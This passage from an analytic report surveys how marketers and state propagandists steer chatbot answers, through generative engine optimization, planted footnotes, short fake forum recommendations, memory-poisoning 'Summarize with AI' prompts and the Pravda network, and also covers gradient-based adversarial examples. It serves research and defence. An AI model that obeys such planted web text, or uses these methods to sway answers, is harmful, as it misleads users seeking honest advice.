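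Models also tend to favour text that closely matches the wording of the question, according to earlier research cited in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024). That helps marketers, who already study what people type into search engines.

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing. In a May 2026 guide to optimizing websites for its AI features, Google (2026) recommends unique and valuable content and says that established search practices still apply.

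### Where optimization becomes manipulation

A shop that describes its products clearly and accurately is doing ordinary optimization. Undisclosed promotion hides who wrote it. A moderator of Reddit's biohackers forum told 404 Media about a thread in which someone asked for advice on cholesterol, posted screenshots from a health app, and added a link to the app after people had replied. The moderator believes the app's creators wrote the thread. Deception goes further by inventing facts, for example by publishing a fake study or reviews of a product that doesn't exist.

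Many cases are harder to classify. Nestaas and colleagues give the example of a website that claims to sell the best and cheapest smartphones because people search for those words. Search marketers consider it good practice to match a page to likely searches. A platform might have to decide whether the claim is true before treating the page as manipulation.

Companies also publish lists of the "best" products and put themselves first. Someone who reads the list on the company's site can see who wrote it and discount it. A chatbot may repeat the ranking as its own advice, and many users never click through to the source. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT cited such lists about 44% of the time when asked for the best of something. Germain doesn't name the study, so the figure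 is hard to check.

Google's spam policies prohibit techniques meant to deceive users or to manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently. People can easily disagree about which techniques count as manipulation, since all optimization aims at prominence.

### Early research on steering answers

The risk was public before the term GEO existed. Greshake and colleagues included manipulated answers among the harms they predicted in February 2023, and in April Willison suggested that people could use prompt injection to promote websites.

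Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term that November. They presented it as help for website owners, who stood to lose visitors as search engines began answering questions directly. They assembled 10,000 questions, each with the text of the top five Google results. For each question they chose one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in several ways, and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from the five pages. One of their measures of a page's visibility was its share of the answer, with more weight on earlier sentences:

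V = Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/N) / Σ |s|

The upper sum covers the sentences that cite the page and the lower sum covers all N sentences in the answer. For each sentence s, |s| is the number of words and pos(s) is its position.

Adding quotations, citations and statistics worked best, raising visibility by up to 40%, which would take a page's score from 20% to 28%. On Perplexity, the gain was up to 37%. Much of the gain comes at the expense of other pages, so it would shrink if every site used the same methods. The paper classes adding statistics as a change that needs no extra content, but a page without figures needs a source for them, and a model told to add some may invent them.

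In 2024, Kumar and Lakkaraju found a way to manipulate a model into ranking a product higher. Nestaas and colleagues point out that the method required access to the model's internal workings and was not tested on a commercial search engine.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) did test real services. They created 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites, and added text meant to sway the model to some of them. They then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to choose between their cameras and real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. According to the conference version of their paper, Copilot recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time before the manipulation and 59.4% afterwards, slightly more often than the real cameras (57.9%).

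The researchers had to tell Copilot to look at their website, which an ordinary shopper wouldn't do. They therefore ran a second test on a page that already ranked well in searches, their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A footnote there claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. The footnote swayed Copilot, GPT-4o and Perplexity, and Copilot and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main website.

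Some of the successful texts contained no instructions. When a model had to choose between add-on tools, wildly exaggerated claims in a tool's description were enough to sway its choice. A defence that stops a model from obeying text on web pages would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The study also examined what happens when competitors copy each other. With four rival products, each seller gained by manipulating the model, whatever the others did. But when several did so, they all got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when given several manipulative pages.

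Nestaas and colleagues warned the affected companies in March 2024. When they published in June, they predicted that such attacks were "likely to emerge in the wild". They gave no date or probability but had identified the method and the motive.

Honest optimization may work just as well for a seller with a decent product, but it offers little to one whose product is bad or doesn't exist. In tests reported in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), rewriting pages to suit the engines' preferences beat adversarial strategies without making the answers less useful.

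### What investigators found in 2026

In February 2026, Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He described an invented contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that almost nobody had ever searched for the topic. The chatbots therefore had no better page to consult, so the test doesn't show that one blog post could change the answer to a popular question.

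The cases that prompted the test are more worrying. Lily Ray, an expert in search marketing, had told Germain that companies were already doing this widely. Germain then found that AI answers about a medical product relied on a company's fake study, and that AI financial advice drew on sponsored content. These examples show that the practice had affected answers about health and finance, but not how often it succeeds.

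The same month, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, and the request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep these instructions between conversations, so one click could affect recommendations weeks later. The instruction arrives in the user's message, so training a model to trust its user over web pages wouldn't help.

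Microsoft found 50 examples of this practice from 31 companies while reviewing links in email traffic over 60 days. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that their makers advertised as a way to get cited by AI. Its count includes attempts whether or not they worked. Its descriptions of ruined businesses and misled parents are hypothetical, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

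On 15 March, China's state broadcaster devoted part of its annual consumer-rights programme to companies that sell placement in AI answers. CGTN (2026), the broadcaster's English-language channel, reports that one seller claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to put a product in the top three on virtually any AI platform. These companies use software to write large numbers of misleading articles and post them through many accounts, so that a model finds the same claim in several places. Some also offer to spread false information about a client's competitors.

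The programme tested the method on a fitness tracker that didn't exist. TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that the software published expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback for the tracker, and that chatbots began recommending it within hours. As with the hot-dog contest, there were no honest pages about the product to contradict the invented ones. But the investigators asked for recommendations in a category full of real products, so this was a harder test than Germain's.

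These services were sold openly on mainstream Chinese shopping sites, where China Media Project (2026) cites prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. It also quotes a seller as saying of clients, "They all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning", although the clients do it themselves. This closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues had found with invented products.

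The size of the trade is uncertain. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites an estimate by the consultancy iiMedia that China's GEO market grew 67% in 2025 to 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion). At the highest advertised price, about 266,000 businesses would have to subscribe all year to reach that total. Large companies may pay much more, but the estimate probably also includes a lot of ordinary marketing.

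### Thirteen words on a forum

Marketers can try to influence a chatbot without a website of their own by posting on forums it reads. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, studied *deep-research agents*, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, to three open research systems called Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages these systems retrieved were on sites where users supply the content, mostly Reddit. Some pages were also retrieved repeatedly, including a YouTube video that OmniThink retrieved for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

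For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that a system retrieved most often and added about 13 words recommending something that didn't exist. They edited the search results before the system received them, so the false recommendations never appeared on the web.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered text | Reports naming the fake item, if retrieved | Reports naming the fake item, all runs |
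| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. It gives the best idea of how often a user would see the fake recommendation, because an attacker can't make a system retrieve the page.

The test made the attack easier in one respect. The systems saw only a short extract of each page, typically about 25 words, so the added text made up roughly a third of what they read from that page. A real comment might not appear in the extract at all. In a second test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three full Reddit threads per topic. The systems named the fake item in 18% to 31% of all reports, so the attack still worked when the false text was a small part of a long page.

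Success depended heavily on the subject. When the systems retrieved the altered text, 45% to 100% of their reports named an invented roadside-assistance service, but 0% to 30% named an invented cryptocurrency investment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the rates may not apply to current commercial products. The researchers couldn't test those products without posting false claims online, so they checked which sources the products cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent. To judge whether the 13 words matter, a marketer would need to know which product customers use.

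Marketers were already manipulating real forums. 404 Media reports that companies advertise brand placement on Reddit specifically to change AI answers. The biohackers forum had banned discussion of peptides, a class of compounds sold as supplements, because sellers were posting so much disguised promotion. The ban came before 404 Media's article on the Cornell study, so the article can't have started the problem, at least on that forum. Zhang and colleagues later simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that didn't exist.

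### An industry that was already there

Nestaas and colleagues forecast this problem in 2024, and everyone Germain interviewed after it appeared called it entirely predictable. The forecast had good reasons behind it. Search marketing was already worth more than $80 billion a year, according to a figure cited by Zhang and colleagues. Its clients were used to paying for visibility, and its workers knew how to produce web pages in bulk. When customers started asking chatbots for recommendations, steering the answers was an obvious new service for the industry to sell.

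Marketers could also measure the results by asking a chatbot the customer's question before and after publishing a page, and Germain's test suggests they may see a change within a day. Someone who registers a package name that a model invented has to wait for strangers to install it, and can't easily tell whether they found it through a model. Marketing also carries less legal risk than malware, and an honest business can move gradually from better product descriptions to self-serving lists to fake reviews.

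A seller can make money from a service that doesn't work if clients believe in it, and the promise of a top-three place comes from the seller. The existing industry was therefore a good reason to forecast that marketers would try to steer chatbot answers, but a weaker reason to forecast that they would succeed.

The lead time depends on which publication counts as the warning. The earliest clearly dated evidence is the October 2025 web archive in which Khodayari and colleagues found hidden promotional text. Germain and Microsoft described named methods and identifiable groups of companies in February 2026.

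| Counted from | To the October 2025 archive | To the February 2026 reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greshake and colleagues predict manipulated answers, February 2023 | 32 months | 36 months |
| Aggarwal and colleagues introduce GEO, November 2023 | 23 months | 27 months |
| Nestaas and colleagues predict use in the wild, June 2024 | 16 months | 20 months |

All of these are probably too long. If iiMedia's growth figure is right, Chinese companies spent about 21 billion yuan on GEO in 2024, and some of that very likely paid for deception.

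Marketers exploited search engines in a similar way, but the early history is hard to date precisely. Walsh dates white text hidden on white backgrounds to around 2001, and Aggarwal and colleagues place the first search engines about three decades before their paper, or around 1993. These rough dates allow for a delay of up to eight years, but hidden text may well have appeared long before 2001, so they can't establish whether marketers exploited chatbots faster than they exploited search engines.

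The search precedent is more useful for predicting what people would try. Google's spam policies still prohibit hidden text, pages stuffed with search terms, and payment for links that raise a site's ranking. The mass-produced articles in China closely resemble these tricks. But search marketers had few ways to push a rival down the rankings, whereas Nestaas and colleagues could make a model ignore a competitor, and Chinese companies now sell that as a service.

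### What the platforms did, and whether it worked

Microsoft added protections to its search assistant after the warning in March 2024. Its 2026 report lists further measures, such as filters for known manipulation and a page where users can view and delete the assistant's saved memories. In several cases, previously reported manipulation no longer worked. This is encouraging, but the finding comes from Microsoft itself, and companies had meanwhile found a new way to manipulate the assistant through its memory.

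Google changed the wording of its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from results. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the change as a clarification, so Google apparently considered such manipulation against the rules already. In July it added a guideline on fake reviews and on paid reviews that don't disclose the payment.

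*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites the Cornell study and argues that the policy is hard to enforce. Google can demote a website that publishes fake reviews, but it can hardly demote all of Reddit because of one comment. Reddit told 404 Media that it has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. That check wouldn't stop a company's employee from writing a short recommendation by hand.

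Zhang and colleagues tested several technical defences. A filter for unnatural text failed because the false recommendations were more fluent than real forum comments. Comparing finished reports didn't help, since the manipulation changed only a sentence or two. Blocking user-written sites stopped the attack. The researchers say this makes the reports worse, but the average quality score for Co-STORM fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score may not capture the loss of first-hand experience, which is often why people consult forums.

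They considered having a model check each source for manipulation, but calculated only the cost. *E-GEO* (2025), a study of product recommendations, offers some evidence that this could help. When its prompt included a simple clause about flagging questionable content, openly manipulative text hurt the seller, and automatic optimization shifted towards more honest-sounding descriptions. The model might still miss false claims that are calm and well written.

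A professor cited in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) advises users to compare several AI tools. This works only if the tools rely on different pages. In the Cornell study, Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of their 181 recurring user-written pages, so a second tool would sometimes repeat the same false claim.

No published figures compare manipulation before and after Google's change, and the available numbers are not reassuring. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that monthly requests for advertisements on low-quality AI-written pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. However, these figures measure advertising on such pages, many of which may never influence a chatbot.

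In a more direct experiment, reported in October, researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and four tools cited it within a week (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect, which could be due to better defences or to competition from other pages. Soon after Germain's article, a Business Insider reporter published a rival hot-dog ranking. The chatbot still named Germain as champion, probably because the reporter's page was competing with several that mentioned Germain's victory, including the BBC's own article about the hoax.

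## State propaganda aimed at chatbots

Governments also have reasons to influence what chatbots say, and a method that works for an invented fitness tracker might also work for an invented war crime. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and use software to translate them into dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024.

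On 26 February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, warned in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* that the network may exist partly to reach AI systems. It used the term *LLM grooming* for publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it and repeat its view of the world. It counted 97 sites and estimated that they published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough because it is based on only two days of articles from each of ten sites, and one site published 52% of the articles in the sample. The true total may well be higher, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites.

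Hardly anyone reads these articles. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites have no search function, and scrolling often fails. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was most likely intended for automated systems.

Poor design and tiny audiences would also fit a cheap operation that rewards its staff for volume. The American Sunlight Project gives two other possible motives, both compatible with grooming. The network's operators may want to saturate the internet so that other sites pick up their material, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in several places. Other sites have picked it up. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages.

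The argument from timing is weaker. The American Sunlight Project says the network began in February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, but elsewhere in the same report says it began in early 2022. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gives April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. If that is right, the operators probably didn't build the network for chatbots, though they could have started targeting them later.

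### What propagandists said they were doing

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who makes Russian propaganda in Moscow, gave the earliest clear statement of intent. He told a roundtable there on 27 January 2025, a month before the American Sunlight Project's warning, that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan created a set of fake local news sites separate from the Pravda network. The network has spread some of his stories, but NewsGuard gives no evidence that he runs it or speaks for it.

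Dougan later boasted that his websites had "infected" about 35% of the world's AI, according to ABC reporting quoted by UTS (2025). He may have taken the number from his critics at NewsGuard, who reported in June 2024 that leading chatbots repeated stories from his sites in about a third of their answers (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims*). Kremlin campaigns also often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*).

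Better evidence of intent emerged in June 2026 about a different organization, the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under American, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents describe a plan to influence search engines and chatbots with false information about politicians and current events. One proposal, for Germany, involved about 200,000 web pages. As a contractor looking for funding, the agency had reason to promise more than it could deliver, but it did act on part of the plan, putting up at least three sites resembling Wikipedia before their hosting company blocked them.

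### What the audits counted

On 6 March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first audit of the Pravda network's influence. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request designed to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of their answers.

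Alyukov and colleagues ran a smaller test that April and found a far lower rate. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's, and repeated each question eight times. In October, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reported on a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue that used 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in each of five languages.

Two more audits followed in 2026. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), the think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian propaganda group. In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that had little or no mainstream coverage.

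| Audit | Chatbots or models | Answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | 34% repeated a false claim; 12% linked to Pravda sites |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% supported a false claim; 8% linked to Pravda sites |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-linked sources; two links to Pravda sites in total |
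| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claims; 31% used them without naming their origin; 52% refuted them |
| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 256 | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated a claim; about 20% and 34% presented it as true |

These audits measure different things. NewsGuard's 34% includes answers that repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious, whereas Alyukov's team counted only answers that confirmed it. GDI's 70% includes answers that named the Russian defence ministry as the source and said its claim was unconfirmed. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 20%. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted citations, which can appear in an accurate answer. FDD (2026), an American think tank's study of state-aligned media, also counted citations, because there is no universal standard for measuring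 bias.

A repeated claim also doesn't show where the chatbot found it. About 151 of NewsGuard's 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a Pravda article making such a claim, and some of those 56 may have refuted it. So at least 95 of the false answers had no such link, though two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini never linked to the Pravda network but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Copilot, which rarely supported a false claim, supplied 28 of the 34 links to the network.

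NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million Pravda articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". That number is the American Sunlight Project's estimate of how many articles the network publishes, but the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited 92 articles.

The 34% rate isn't unusual for false claims either. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that NewsGuard's broader test later in 2025 found chatbots repeating false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributes the rise to chatbots searching the web and answering some questions they used to decline. These changes may have helped propagandists more than their own efforts did.

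### When propaganda is all there is to find

A *data void* is a topic on which little reliable material exists. Golebiewski and boyd described the problem for search engines in 2019, and it also affects chatbots that search the web. A chatbot asked about a famous false claim will find plenty of articles debunking it, but if only pro-Kremlin sites have covered a claim, the chatbot will find their articles, even if nobody wrote them with chatbots in mind.

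The results of Alyukov and colleagues fit this explanation. None of the 96 answers to general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, linked to the Pravda network. Links appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 answers to questions about obscure claims, such as the claim that there are American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Sophia Freuden of the American Sunlight Project describes the same pattern in Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025), a report by Nordic fact-checkers. Freuden says that chatbots answer well about famous falsehoods but are much more likely to cite Pravda sites on niche topics.

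State propaganda can affect chatbots' answers without any plan to influence models. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The Russian defence ministry had said so, and the state media outlets TASS and Sputnik had reported it. All three would very likely have done the same if chatbots didn't exist. Across eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

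Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, not grooming, probably explain most of the links. They argue that successful grooming would produce links across all kinds of questions. This is unconvincing because grooming would probably work first where there is least competition, as marketers' false claims do. They also argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas Pravda sites copy everything. This is unconvincing too, because a network that copies everything also fills data voids.

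Riddle likewise argues that the findings of NewsGuard and Alyukov's team are compatible. A data void explains how a false page gets into an answer but not why somebody published it.

The 8% is also less precise than it would be if the 416 answers were independent. The researchers tested 52 combinations of chatbot and question, and repeating a question usually gave the same result. All 34 links came from five of those combinations. A different choice of 13 questions could easily have halved or doubled the rate.

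### How the choice of questions sets the rate

In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited Russian state-linked sources. The rate was 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones, which demanded material to support a fixed opinion. The overall 18% is an average of three equally large groups. If nine in ten questions had been neutral, with the rest split evenly, the same chatbots would have scored

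0.90 × 11% + 0.05 × 18% + 0.05 × 24% = 12%

Small changes in a question's wording may also affect chatbots' answers. NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, and six of ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers linked to the Pravda network. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the chatbots, dates and outcomes differed, but a question that assumes a falsehood invites the chatbot to explain it.

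The choice of topic probably has the largest effect. GDI looked for claims that reliable outlets hadn't covered, so its 70% describes the hardest cases. The table's rows can't be read as a trend, because each audit used different questions. Measuring a trend would require asking comparable, equally obscure questions every year.

None of the audits used a representative sample of real users' questions, so none can estimate how often people encounter propaganda in ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on what people ask. Until companies do, the audits are best read as tests of how chatbots answer difficult questions.

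### Propaganda in training data

The audits mostly concern material that chatbots find by searching. Grooming in the strict sense would change what a model learns in training, so that it repeats a claim without searching. That would be harder to undo, because a developer can block a website from search results in a day but may have to retrain a model to remove a claim it has learned.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the Common Crawl archive, which many developers use for training, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny share of the archive. DFRLab's prediction that the articles will "almost certainly" skew future models goes beyond its evidence. It couldn't test the effect because the training data for the model it used ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed.

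Its tests on older propaganda had mixed results. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word when given the opening sentence. But it reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Developers filter their training data, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. And even if the model can recite an article from its first line, it may not repeat the article's claims when asked a question.

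State media can influence models through training even when it isn't aimed at them. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that models are more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less press freedom. The comparison between countries is correlational, but there is an obvious mechanism. Governments that control the press shape much of the text available in their languages, and models learn from that text.

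### Intent, attempt and effect

Much of the disagreement about the Pravda network comes from treating three claims as one. *Intent* means somebody wants to change models' answers, *attempt* means they have acted on that wish, and *effect* means the answers differ from what they would otherwise have been. Dougan's talk is evidence of intent. The Social Design Agency's documents and websites together are evidence of intent and an attempt. Waight and colleagues found an effect that can occur without intent or an attempt.

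The Pravda network's effect on chatbots is uncertain because the network mostly repeats what others have published. When the Nordic fact-checkers asked in Danish whether a Dane had died in an attack on a Ukrainian aviation school, Copilot wrongly answered yes and cited only the Danish Pravda site. Asked in Swedish, it gave the same wrong answer but linked to a Romanian news story, so it might have made the mistake in Danish even without the Pravda site.

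Measuring the effect requires removing the suspect sites and asking again. GDI did this with Claude, using a blocklist of 191 sites. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit, but the result suggests that the claims also reach Claude by other routes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing sites from a multilingual model's training data, which may have the same limitation.

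Conversion means deliberate use of a model error, so a forecast of it should be judged by whether someone attempted an attack, even if the attack failed. A speech or an unexecuted plan is not enough, nor is a false answer caused by a data void, which may involve no attacker. Evidence of intent is also necessary, because without it a propaganda site aimed at chatbots looks like any other propaganda site. Whether the attack works is a separate forecast, which matters more to people who use chatbots.

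By this standard, the Pravda network is a probable conversion, because its purpose has only been inferred. If Dougan's talk accurately described what his sites were doing, conversion had happened by January 2025, 23 months after Greshake and colleagues predicted manipulated answers and a month before the American Sunlight Project's warning. If only documents and working websites count, the first public evidence came in June 2026, 40 months after the prediction and 16 months after the warning. The attempt itself may have begun much earlier, because the Social Design Agency's documents go back to 2023.

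## Demonstrated weaknesses that attackers have used little or not at all

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on image classifiers, voice assistants and the way agents fetch software, but there appears to be no confirmed case of criminals using any of the three. Every failure mode described earlier in this report has at least one suspected case of criminal use, so someone who studied only those might conclude that criminals nearly always adopt a working attack once researchers publish it.

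### Small changes that fool a classifier

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, for example by recognizing a road sign or flagging an email as spam. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, December 2013) reported that a change to an image could make a network misclassify it, even when the change was so slight that a person would hardly notice. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images, so an attacker might not need access to the target model.

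Such inputs became known as *adversarial examples*, and researchers soon suggested what attackers might do with them. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) mentions risks to self-driving cars and medical image analysis. Most of the later research on defences assumes that the attacker starts with an ordinary input x, whose correct label is y, and looks for the small change δ that makes the model's error L as large as possible:

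δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers usually search for δ with the model's *gradient*, which measures how the error changes when each part of the input changes slightly.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers have little reason to respect the limit ε. The most popular example in adversarial example research was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car would misread. Anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down.

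The paper sorts attacks by what the attacker has to preserve, and looks for a realistic example of each.

| What limits the attacker | Realistic example | What attackers did or could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody may be able to tell that the input has changed | None found | |
| The content has to survive | Streaming a boxing match without permission | Pirates made large, obvious changes, such as cropping the picture |
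| The input has to look normal | Passing face recognition while guards watch | Wear any disguise that looks real |
| The message or program has to work | Spam and malware | Spammers made images from scratch, and malware authors disguised their code |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone by its face recognition | Hackers had already demonstrated this on one phone |

Only the first row requires an invisible change, and it is the only row without an example. In the other rows, subtlety might help an attacker but isn't necessary.

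Whether attackers use adversarial examples depends on the definition. Gilmer and colleagues count any input an attacker designs to make a model err, and by that definition spammers were using them decades ago. The narrower technique of using a model's gradient to calculate a small change to an input seems to have been used only in research.

### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for real attacks that used the narrower technique and found none in the AI Incident Database. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector gave borderline scores to about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found evasion tricks that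 phishers had known for decades.

This is the most direct evidence of what attackers do, but the sample could have missed the best attacks. If a phisher had calculated a change that made the detector confident the page was harmless, the page would not have received a borderline score and so would not have been in the sample. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the work in February 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

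Later papers have repeated the finding without testing it again. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites it, and so does *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which states that no concrete evidence exists of any real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. The original finding and these two papers all rest on the same search from 2022, so they are not three independent confirmations.

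One apparent counterexample is *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, a public database of AI threats. It classes the discovery of adversarial examples in a commercial phishing detector's logs as an incident. This may be the same material that Apruzzese's team examined. In the broad sense, "adversarial example" includes a page that phishers disguised with an old trick, so the label doesn't establish that anyone used a gradient.

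Other supposed attacks were research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews allegedly real cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. In some, academics had attacked working products without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack them. In others, the attack wouldn't have achieved what a real attacker would want.

### Why the technique stayed in the laboratory

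The best-supported explanation for why attackers have made little use of these weaknesses is that they had easier methods. In a 2021 contest, entrants tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese's team, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winners were the last. The third-placed team's method may therefore be better for a criminal whose time is worth more than the extra queries.

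Researchers had given little attention to the money and effort that attacks require. Apruzzese's team found that 88 of the 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. The number of papers is therefore a much better guide to researchers' interests than to which attacks would be profitable.

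Some demonstrated attacks have also seen little use because they are hard to carry out outside the laboratory. In a 2024 talk, Mathis Hammel showed an altered image of a stop sign that a model classified as a speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence. When Hammel photographed the same image with a phone, the model correctly classified it as a stop sign with 97.6% confidence. The attack required an exact copy of the image file and full access to the model. But Hammel also said that larger stickers make an attack less sensitive to noise, and that an attacker can work without gradients. The difficulty is therefore greatest for subtle changes, which attackers seldom need.

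*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* points out that an intruder on a computer network normally can't see inside the model that monitors the network or query it freely. The features the model measures also depend on each other, so the intruder can't freely change just one. Attacks that transfer between models, as in Szegedy's experiment, reduce the need for access to the model but don't remove the constraints on changing features.

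There is little evidence that defenders fixed the models themselves. According to Gilmer and colleagues, other researchers had shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the basic weakness is still common in convolutional networks, the type most associated with image recognition.

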